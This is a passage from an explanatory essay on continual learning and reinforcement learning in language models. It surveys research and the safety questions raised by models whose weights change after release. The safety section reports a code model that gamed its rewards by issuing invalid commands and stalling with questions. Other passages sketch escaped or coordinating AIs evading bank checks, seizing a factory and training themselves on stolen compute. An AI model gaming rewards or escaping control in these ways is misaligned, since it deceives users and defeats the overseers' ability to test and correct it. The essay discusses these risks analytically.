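A simplified version of attention makes his point exact. Without the softmax and the scaling, the output is Σ_i v_i(k_i · q), which equals (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ)q. The sum in brackets is a matrix, and it acts on q as a matrix of weights would. Each token the model reads adds another term to that matrix, so reading changes what the layer computes next. The model also has enough space to store what it reads. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token holds about 164 billion numbers after a million tokens, which is more than the number of weights in many models.

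Training can improve what the cache contains. Because long contexts are slow and expensive to serve, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained a much smaller cache in advance for a given set of documents and used it in place of the full one. The system could then handle 26 times as much work in the same time at similar quality. A cache can evidently hold learned content in compact form while the model stays fixed. But a separate training algorithm produced that content beforehand, and it is still disputed whether a model can write itself an equally good cache simply by reading and thinking.

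A third participant raised another difficulty. The cache at a given layer contains only what the layers below it worked out, and the keys in the first layer depend on little more than the token itself. A deep insight about matrices is therefore stored in the upper layers, and the early layers of the next pass can reach it only through words. The critic agreed with this description but thought that words might be enough. At the full stop after a good explanation, even fairly low layers could hold a rich summary of the new concept, and later passes could look it up there.

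Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such explanations. If the model were given long tasks that it could solve only by learning something on the way, training would favour attempts in which it tried several explanations of a new idea, noticed which ones didn't help, and kept the ones it could use. Byrnes's argument doesn't show that this is impossible, and such learning becomes more useful as tasks get longer. But the critic thought current models were bad at this, doubted that pretraining alone would build the ability, and called reinforcement learning an inefficient way to get it. He also conceded that AI might need purpose-built learning algorithms before it could automate AI research.

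Byrnes's narrow claim is that predicting a learner's moves is a poor way to acquire its ability to keep learning, and it holds up well in the exchange. His stronger claim looks more like a reasonable guess about what training will achieve in practice than a proof.

### Networks trained on records of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to do what Byrnes says can't be done. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, they set out to put a whole learning algorithm into a frozen transformer. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved the learners' observations, actions and rewards, from their first attempts to competence. Then they trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action a_t from its history h_{t−1} and its current observation o_t, by minimising the sum of −log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t) over all the records.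 Each stretch of history covered several attempts at the task, and the learners kept improving, so the best prediction was often an action slightly better than the recent ones.

At test time the weights stayed fixed, and the transformer improved at a new task as its initially empty context filled with its own attempts. In one task, Dark Room, an agent on a 9 × 9 grid is given its own position but has to find an invisible goal, with 20 moves per attempt. In another, it has to find a hidden key and then a hidden door, whose possible positions give 81 × 81 = 6,561 tasks. A third is set in a three-dimensional maze that the agent receives only as pixels. Laskin and colleagues report that the transformer learned in a variety of such settings, and with less experience than the algorithm whose records it was trained on.

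Byrnes thinks this research confuses learning how to learn with learning things from a teacher. A clerk who has watched colleagues hunt for lost invoices will find the next one faster than they did because she already knows the usual hiding places, not because she is a better learner. In the same way, the transformer's weights may already encode how rooms like Dark Room work, so that it uses its context only to keep track of where the goal was. The small amount of new information involved supports his view. The goal's location, one square out of 81, is about 6.3 bits, and the locations of the key and the door together are about 12.7. A deep Q-network, by contrast, stores what it has learned in hundreds of thousands of weights.

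One of the experiments is harder to dismiss because its test reversed the pattern of rewards seen in training. The network had 100 pulls to find out which of ten levers gave rewards. In training, the rewards were under odd-numbered levers 95% of the time, and in the test they were under even-numbered ones 95% of the time. A network that had only absorbed its teacher's habits should have kept pulling the odd-numbered levers. The transformer trained on learning records coped better with the reversal than RL², an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train a network to adapt over several attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play did poorly.

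So this transformer seems to have picked up something of the teacher's way of learning, but that method was very simple. For each lever a, the teaching algorithm needs only the number of pulls so far, n_a, and the average reward, m_a. The standard version chooses the lever with the highest m_a + c√(ln t / n_a), where t is the total number of pulls and c sets how much the algorithm favours levers it has rarely tried. For ten levers, that means keeping track of 20 numbers, which a network can easily do in its activations.

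Byrnes proposed a sharper test, in which researchers would end the training records well before the teacher reached its best performance and then check whether the imitator kept improving beyond anything in those records. He knew of no experiment that had shown such improvement. One participant in the discussion thought a later study had, but withdrew the example when it became clear that the imitator had probably trained on a much longer record than the published graph showed.

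Newer systems cover more realistic tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) describes a frozen model tested on 46 new tasks from ten domains, with a few expert demonstrations in its context. It reached 102% of the demonstrator's score in simulated driving, 100% on a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains that involve managing energy in buildings. This is useful learning from context, and a firm could use it to teach a machine a new job, but it is mostly learning by example, and 102% is barely better than the demonstrator. AIs that had to take over a chip factory against the will of its staff couldn't count on anyone to demonstrate the work, though they might find recordings of it.

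### Unfamiliar games

Most tests of language models measure what a model can already do. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, complains that people in the field constantly discuss how smart AI agents are but hardly ever discuss how much they learn. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is one attempt to measure learning. It puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to act to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. People can solve every environment.

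When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a second harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI. Such features control what stays in the context as the record of past moves grows, for example by replacing older parts with a summary.

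The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is between two models that were trained differently. Astra may be much better at learning from its context, or it may have trained on many similar games, so that less was new to it. Both may be true, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

The gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other is more informative, because both scores come from the same model. Its weights could evidently support nearly perfect play, and the handling of its context caused most of the shortfall on the standard harness. This is evidence against the view that memory outside the weights is nearly worthless. It also means that a safety evaluator who had used only the standard harness would have badly underestimated how well Astra can find its way in an unfamiliar environment.

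Even so, the 99.9% result doesn't refute Byrnes. A game that people can work out on their first try doesn't require weeks of building concepts on top of other concepts. Its objects, obstacles and goals are probably variations on things the model knows from pretraining. Byrnes expects frozen models to do well on such games, since he thinks people gain little from their ability to learn when they have only a minute to use it. The result also doesn't show that Astra gets better at these games from one month to the next.

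A test that could decide between Byrnes and his critic would need a subject that takes talented people months to master and doesn't closely resemble anything in the training data. It would also need to give the model the best available harness and compare its work on the first day with its work at the end of those months, because a high final score might only reflect what the model could already do at the start.

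## What happens when a model's weights are updated on the job?

Byrnes's argument is about models with fixed weights. The obvious way to change the weights on the job is to keep training the model. The pump firm could train its model every night on the day's emails and ledgers, using next-token prediction as in pretraining.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They further trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The model then got every detail right on only 9% of questions about the disasters. Without the extra training, but with the right article in its context, it got 91%. The articles contained the answers and the model could understand them, but the training did a poor job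 of getting them into the weights.

### Why simply continuing the training fails

One cause of trouble is catastrophic forgetting. Suppose L_A is the model's error on an old task and L_B its error on a new one. Training on the new task changes the weights by −η∇L_B, where η is a small step size, and this changes the old error by about

−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

In a model with two weights, the gradients might be (3, 1) for the old task and (−2, 1) for the new one. Their dot product is −6 + 1 = −5, so with η = 0.01 the step raises the old error by about 0.05. If the gradients were at right angles, the dot product would be zero and the step would barely change the old error.

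*What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that gradients for different tasks tend to be closer to perpendicular in wider networks, which is one reason to expect large pretrained models to forget less. It also cites evidence that much of the damage from forgetting is near the output, while earlier layers keep a good deal of the old knowledge, so a little retraining can restore a lost skill. Transformer, however, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Whichever is right, even a recoverable loss is a nuisance to the pump firm if it spoils the month-end report.

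A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that earlier training makes it worse at learning new things. For example, some of its units may end up outputting zero for every input. Such a unit passes back no error signal, so further training can't revive it. Normalisation layers and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) reduce the problem, and language models commonly use both. But the problem would have much longer to build up in a model that had to learn for years.

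A model on the job also gets too few examples to learn from. The graduate worked out the warehouse's return codes from perhaps a dozen busy weeks, but training by small steps needs far more examples than that, especially when the feedback is noisy. If users accept 25% of a model's suggestions and an update raises this to 26%, a tester would need about 30,000 suggestions from each version to detect the difference reliably. An accounts department that judged 50 suggestions each working day would need over two years to collect them for one version.

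Finally, someone or something has to decide what is worth learning. Next-token prediction trains the model on an email's legal footer just as much as on the one sentence that explains the return codes. Feedback from people is also hard to interpret. The finance director may have rejected a forecast because it lacked last year's figures, or because she was in a hurry. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experience and work out what problem it was solving. Nobody had demonstrated this. In the methods that follow, people still do much of that work.

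### Retraining on records of use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, gets round the shortage of examples by pooling its users. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turns the users' reactions into rewards. In a simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

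0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Nobody has to tell it which suggestions those are. Training estimates the gradient of the expected reward J from the users' reactions,

∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

and adjusts the weights accordingly. This formula holds only for data from the current version of the model. After each step, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

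The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned to stop making suggestions that users would have rejected.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model for longer programming jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its evaluations to check for significant regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. In a comparison run on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

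The gains are modest and Cursor measured them itself, but they come from a commercial model in everyday use. With a new version every five hours, Composer is close to being a single model that keeps learning. Every user gets the same weights, so it can learn what programmers tend to like but not how one firm's warehouse works. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would have much less data to learn from.

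### Using the model as its own teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues designed their method, self-distillation, for cases where there is no reward but someone can show how to do the job. Suppose the graduate has written a good reply to a late payer. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the payer's email x together with her reply c as an example. Another copy, the student, receives only the email and writes its own answer y. The teacher then computes how probable each token of that answer would be for a model that has seen the example, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The aim is to reduce

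D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)) = E[log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)]

which is zero when student and teacher agree completely. (In practice, a version with the two distributions swapped worked best.) Afterwards the student can write such replies without an example in its context.

Ordinary fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce the expert's exact words, which may be quite unlike anything the model would have written. That requires larger changes in behaviour, which tend to cause more forgetting. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a fine-tuned model diverged from the original by 1.26 units. The teacher, which was the same model given examples, diverged by only 0.68 units, yet it solved every problem. Without examples, the model solved 42%.

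On the disaster questions, the model gave fully correct answers 89% of the time after self-distillation and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, the scores were 98% and 80%. Shenfeld and colleagues also used self-distillation to teach one model to answer science questions, then to use software tools, and then to do medical reasoning. It kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones, while a fine-tuned model started to lose each skill once training on the next began.

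Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as fine-tuning and four times as long. The method also depends on how well the model learns from context. On the science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for much larger models, but learning three skills is much less demanding than six months in a job, and self-distillation did not eliminate forgetting.

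The dependence on context also limits self-distillation, because a model that can't make sense of linear algebra textbooks in its context can't teach their contents to a copy of itself. But the limit could rise as the model learns. A student that has absorbed chapter one can use its updated weights to read chapter two, then serve as the teacher for that chapter. Byrnes thinks a model with fixed weights can't make this kind of progress. Whether self-distillation can sustain it for dozens of chapters is an open question, since the disaster articles used to test it contained new facts about a familiar kind of event and required no new concepts.

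### Layers that change while the model reads

Some researchers build the learning into the model's normal operation. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trained models that update their weights as they read. The attention layers cover only the last 8,000 or so tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a training step on the text it has just read:

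W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (average gradient of the prediction loss over the last 1,000 tokens)

A text of 128,000 tokens therefore leads to 128 updates. The updates change only some of the feed-forward layers (the layers that process each token separately), all in the last quarter of the network. Tandon and colleagues placed a second feed-forward layer beside each of these, which stays fixed and protects what the model learned in pretraining.

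The starting weights W_0 need special preparation. During the main training, the model practises on one text after another, and the developer adjusts W_0 so that the model predicts as well as possible once the updates have begun. In a small demonstration, updates from ordinary starting weights barely helped, but updates from prepared ones worked almost as well as attention to the full text.

With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, the method predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at recalling details. It found a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, so it probably found the passkey only when it was in that part. The weight updates kept something useful about the earlier text, but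 not the passkey. Tandon and colleagues compare this to a student who remembers the intuition from an old lecture but not the lecturer's first word. Losing such details might be acceptable in an accounts department, which can keep invoice numbers in a database. But in these experiments the weights are reset to W_0 for every new text, so the model doesn't carry what it learns from one text to the next.

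In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a model, Hope, that learns at several speeds. They observe that in a standard transformer, attention responds to every new token while the feed-forward weights never change after training, with nothing in between. Hope has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. The fast blocks learn quickly but soon forget, and the model can partly recover what they lost from the slow blocks, which change little. Another part of Hope learns how to adjust its own updates. In three tests where new categories of text kept arriving, a model with Hope's design was more accurate than in-context learning and the other continual-learning methods tested.

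Liu doubts that this is a breakthrough. He told Transformer that the design was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". According to the same article, Hope wasn't tested on acquiring new skills in real-world settings, and its versions had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading commercial model. Ali Behrouz himself doubted that what he had presented would be enough.

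### Writing a document into the weights

It is also possible to train one network to write weight updates for another. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, did this at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Their updates take the form of a LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). The adapter leaves a large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

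W′ = W + αBA

If W is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.2% as many. The factor α sets the strength of the adapter.

The writing network H takes in a document c and produces the whole adapter in one pass. Charakorn and colleagues trained it on a very large number of documents, with questions x and answers y about each, to reduce

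D_KL(p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x))

Given the adapter but not the document, the model should answer as the original model would with the document in its context. For a long document, H produces an adapter for each part and then joins them.

The test model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model with the adapter but without the passage reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. Writing the adapter took less than a second. Training an adapter for each passage in the usual way took about 40 seconds even when the researchers trained it on the test question itself, and over 100 seconds when they had to generate practice questions first. In another test, H had trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens, but it could store a four-digit number from a text of about 40,000 tokens almost perfectly. Gemma's context window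 holds only 8,000.

*Internalizer* (October 2026) applied the idea to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens when given the true text before each one, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. But the model was still far from having memorized the document. If errors were independent, it would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 4% of the time (0.849²⁰). The developers describe the system as a basis for further work and hadn't yet measured how much it helps with real tasks.

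These adapters are a fast way to store what a document contains, but they don't show that a model can get better at a job. The network that writes them learns to imitate a model that has the document in its context, so an adapter is unlikely to teach the model much that it couldn't have learned by reading the document.

### A separate model for every user

What a graduate learns about her own firm is of little use to other firms, and some of it is confidential. A model that learned on the job as she does would need separate weights for each firm, or at least separate changes to the weights. Storing a full copy of the largest models for each customer would be expensive. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so copies for a million customers would take up 2 million terabytes. An adapter (a small set of weights that modifies the model) with 0.1% as many weights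 takes up 2 gigabytes, so a million adapters would take up 2,000 terabytes.

Storing a separate copy of the weights for each customer costs less than running and training it. To answer a question, a server has to move the model's weights from memory to its processors. When many customers share the same weights, the server can do this once for a whole batch of questions. Giving each customer a full copy would eliminate that saving. With adapters, customers still share the main model, and the server only adds each customer's small correction. Training needs several times more memory than answering questions, because the usual algorithms keep extra numbers for every weight they change.

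So learning for individual customers will probably begin with adapters. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter with a billion extra weights would be large, though, about the size of the whole of Hope. It is still unclear whether an adapter could hold what someone learns over years in a job.

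### Do systems learn from one session to the next?

In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on Continual Learning Bench, Asawa (2026) separates what a system has learned from what it could already do by running it twice. In one run the system keeps what it stored from earlier tasks, and in the other the testers wipe its memory after each task. The difference between the scores is the gain from experience.

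In one set of tasks, a system answers questions about an unfamiliar database. At first it needs many queries to find out how the tables are related, but a system that learns should need fewer as it goes on. Partway through, the testers rename columns and alter formats. The system then has to work out which of its lessons still apply.

Leaving all earlier experience in the context gave the best results, even when Asawa took cost into account. More expensive systems that manage the model's memory did worse. In one failure, a model forecast sales too low after feedback that its previous forecast was too high, then too high again after further feedback. Another model had useful notes from earlier work on medical studies but wrongly treated them as notes on a different study.

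We can't yet tell from this whether weight updates would do better, because the first release mostly covered systems that manage their context. Asawa plans to add methods that change weights, and he accepts that plain context might work less well over longer series of tasks. He also criticises the common test of training a model on tasks A, B and C in turn and checking whether it still remembers A. Such tests often don't account for how much experience the model needed, and a leading model may already know the tasks from pretraining. The first criticism applies to the three-skill experiment with self-distillation, which showed that the model could keep its skills but not that it could learn them from as few examples as a person would need.

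The products on sale by December 2026 mostly avoided the problem by storing text. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most chat platforms have some form of written memory. Transformer explains that Claude's memory is a separate database and does not change the model's weights. Google's Vertex AI platform lets businesses train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models, which changes the weights a business uses, but only when someone sets up a training job. Cursor's models learn from use, through new versions that all users share. No large developer appears to have released a general assistant whose weights change separately for each customer as it works.

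### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

If a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026, according to Transformer. Stored notes already cause a milder form of this problem, since a model with six months of notes may act differently from the one the developer tested. An inspector can read those notes and delete a worrying line, but nobody can yet read a change to a billion weights in the same way.

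Repeating the tests is practical as long as there is only one current version. Cursor can evaluate each new Composer because it produces at most about five a day, although a thorough search for dangerous abilities would probably take longer than the five hours between versions. If a million firms had copies that learned every night, the developer would have a million new models to test every morning. It could test a sample, or the copies that had changed most, but would probably still miss a rare problem. A fault in one copy would also be weaker evidence about the others, and a correction that worked on one might fail on another. Adapters help because the developer can remove one to restore the original model, but only if somebody notices the problem.

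The copies' values might drift as well. Composer, a real system that learns from its users, offers a small example. At first, Cursor excluded failed tool calls from the training data if the command was invalid. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success on a hard job. A valid attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 it gets for a deliberately invalid command. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

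Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, since users want their work done and complain when it isn't. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, but the reward may well not capture this. A finance director who enjoys cheerful forecasts will reward them, and there may be no one else watching her department's private copy of the model. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could also train it to behave badly, whereas at present they have to persuade it again each time.

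Drift can happen without any bad incentive. In the self-distillation experiments, students sometimes began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although they had not been given any text. They had learned this from a teacher that had. The habit is harmless and easy to suppress, but it shows that a student can learn unintended behavior from its teacher.

One copy can also share what it learns with the others. A 2-gigabyte adapter takes less than two seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. An AI that had worked out how a bank was checking its transfers could pass the skill to thousands of copies in an afternoon, while people would have to train each other one by one. A bad habit or a hidden goal could spread in the same way. Different models may also be able to share some lessons. Charakorn and colleagues used a model that processes images to write adapters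 for a text-only model, which could then sort pictures into ten categories with 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

Combining what many copies have learned is harder. Updates from different jobs can damage each other for the same reason that new training damages old skills. Doc-to-LoRA joined about 40 adapters before its recall began to fall, but they all came from a single document with one fact to remember. Sharing a single skill quickly therefore looks realistic, while pooling everything that thousands of copies have learned remains speculative. Sharing single skills would already help a group of AIs in a long contest with people who keep changing their defences.

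### Could AI companies choose to do without it?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that doing without continual learning might be a way to keep AI safe. If the weights stay fixed, tests done before release remain more informative, the copies' weights can't diverge, and a correction works for all of them. An inspector could check fairly easily that the weights hadn't changed by computing a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, and comparing it with the hash of the model that passed the tests.

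For now, companies seem to lose little by not letting deployed copies update their own weights. Keeping separate weights is expensive, and plain context did better than more elaborate memory on the Berkeley benchmark. A few leading companies could probably agree not to allow such updates, and they might keep to the agreement while they had little to gain by cheating.

Companies will be more tempted to update weights on the job if the updates start to work well. An assistant that learned a firm's business would be worth far more than one that had to look everything up, and the first company to sell it could take customers from all the others. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. The companies also don't control the methods. Shenfeld and colleagues, Charakorn and colleagues, and Tandon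 and colleagues have published their code, and *Internalizer* worked on an open model that anyone with enough hardware can modify. A limit that bound only three or four companies would leave everyone else free to continue.

The scope of a ban on weight updates would also be hard to settle. A ban on weight changes in individual copies would still allow Cursor's practice of learning from all its users and releasing a new version every five hours. A ban that covered this practice would have to specify how often a company may update a model, which would also affect urgent safety fixes. Neither ban would cover a system that learns through its context and notes, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that these can replace weight updates for most purposes.

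A more modest rule might last longer. Companies could require safety tests before any learned change reaches more than a few users, keep a record of every adapter, and use only fixed weights in models with access to sensitive systems. They would lose some convenience but could still offer the product, so they would have less reason to break the rule.

None of these rules would bind an AI that had escaped with its own weights. A model good enough at programming to escape could read the published methods for continual learning and, with enough stolen computing power, train itself on its own experience. Companies could make such an escape less likely and easier to predict by forgoing continual learning, but they couldn't count on the escaped model to stay unchanged.

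## Does reinforcement learning give models general ability or separate skills?

An escaped model that trained itself on its own experience would need some way to tell good work from bad. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), people provide this by building the tasks and the programs that check the answers. This training may make a model good only at what its developers thought to check, or it may make the model better at solving problems in general. In the first case, someone would have to build another training task for every new skill.

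### How a checked answer changes the weights

Suppose a prompt x asks the model to find an error planted in the pump firm's ledger, and each answer y earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write the score, or advantage, of attempt i as

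A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Say two of eight attempts find the error. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then moves the weights in the direction

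Σ_i A_i ∇log π_θ(y_i | x)

which makes the two successful answers more probable and the six failures less so. (Practical versions also limit how much a single update can change the model.) The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every token in a successful attempt therefore gets the same push, even the tokens of a wrong turn that the model later corrected. It takes many attempts before the useful steps stand out from the useless ones.

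If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the weights don't move. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. It also learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of groups (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), so the developer has to keep finding tasks that the current model can solve some of the time. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they ignored groups with identical rewards and stopped using any task that the model had learned to solve in at least 90% of attempts.

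### One bit, however long the attempt

A pass-or-fail result answers a single yes-or-no question. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 bits when it is 25%, and 0.14 bits when it is 2%. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where the model gets a correct answer after every token. Each answer carries up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can already guess much of the text. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token attempt that ends in a pass or a fail yields at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a 2025 model would write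 about a million tokens on programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two. At that length, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of compute.

Tasks that last for weeks yield information even more slowly. Suppose a model practises supplier negotiations that take six weeks and end with or without a signed contract. A thousand copies negotiating in parallel would produce at most 1,000 bits in those six weeks, about as much as 330 tokens of late pretraining. Faster chips wouldn't help, because the suppliers would still take days to reply. The developer could use simulated suppliers instead, but the model would then learn to negotiate with the simulation, and that skill might not transfer to real suppliers.

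These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that they may matter less than they seem to. Much of what pretraining offers is nearly useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is always useful. Partial credit also raises the limit. The developer could score the contract on price and delivery date, and score progress every week. But someone would have to decide what counts as good progress by the third week, and set new standards for every other kind of work.

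### New abilities or better odds?

The update can only reinforce answers that the model has already produced. It is therefore unclear whether RLVR teaches a model anything or just makes it more likely to do what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p each time,

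pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a p = 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.99). If training raised p to 90%, users would see a large improvement, even though the original model could already solve the problem occasionally.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Training can have this effect if it makes some solutions more likely at the expense of others. For example, the original model might solve each of two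 problems 2% of the time. If training raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, the average score on one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model had got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Some of the benefit is even available without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, favouring text to which the original model assigns a high probability. With a single answer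 per problem, it did about as well as a model trained with GRPO.

The replies come mostly from longer or better-arranged training. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a run of about 2,000 training steps in which a model with 1.5 billion weights found strategies that the original model lacked. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test. The team invented a programming language for an old computer game about sorting robots and wrote puzzles that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR, with an all-or-nothing reward, did not help because every attempt failed. Rewarding the model for the share of checks its program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no program fully correct. When the team switched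 back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

The original model's 12,800 failed attempts in a row suggest that its average chance of success was below about 1 in 4,000, which is too low to be useful, though no number of failures could prove it was zero. Partial credit evidently improved the model enough for the stricter reward to work.

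Cai and colleagues gave models a start on hard problems in another way. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that a model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to these problems, then returned to GRPO. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's answers expanded the range of problems their models could solve.

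By late 2026, researchers were mostly asking when each effect occurs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,024 attempts and most often found that training had reduced the share of problems solved, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics alone raised the share solved from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed one that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers. The original model may also use some of these strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in so small a sample.

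*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes predicting which effect will occur by measuring whether the model ever produces a complete solution in a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when given that step alone. A model that passes both tests only needs to produce complete solutions more often. If it can compute f(x) and g(x) but never f(g(x)), it has to learn to combine them, and if it can't do the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every step still failed to improve when they never hit on a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start improving. The tasks were artificial, but a larger controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), points the same way. It found that reinforcement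 learning helped most when pretraining had included a few hard problems. In that case, it added over 22 points to pass@128 on even harder problems.

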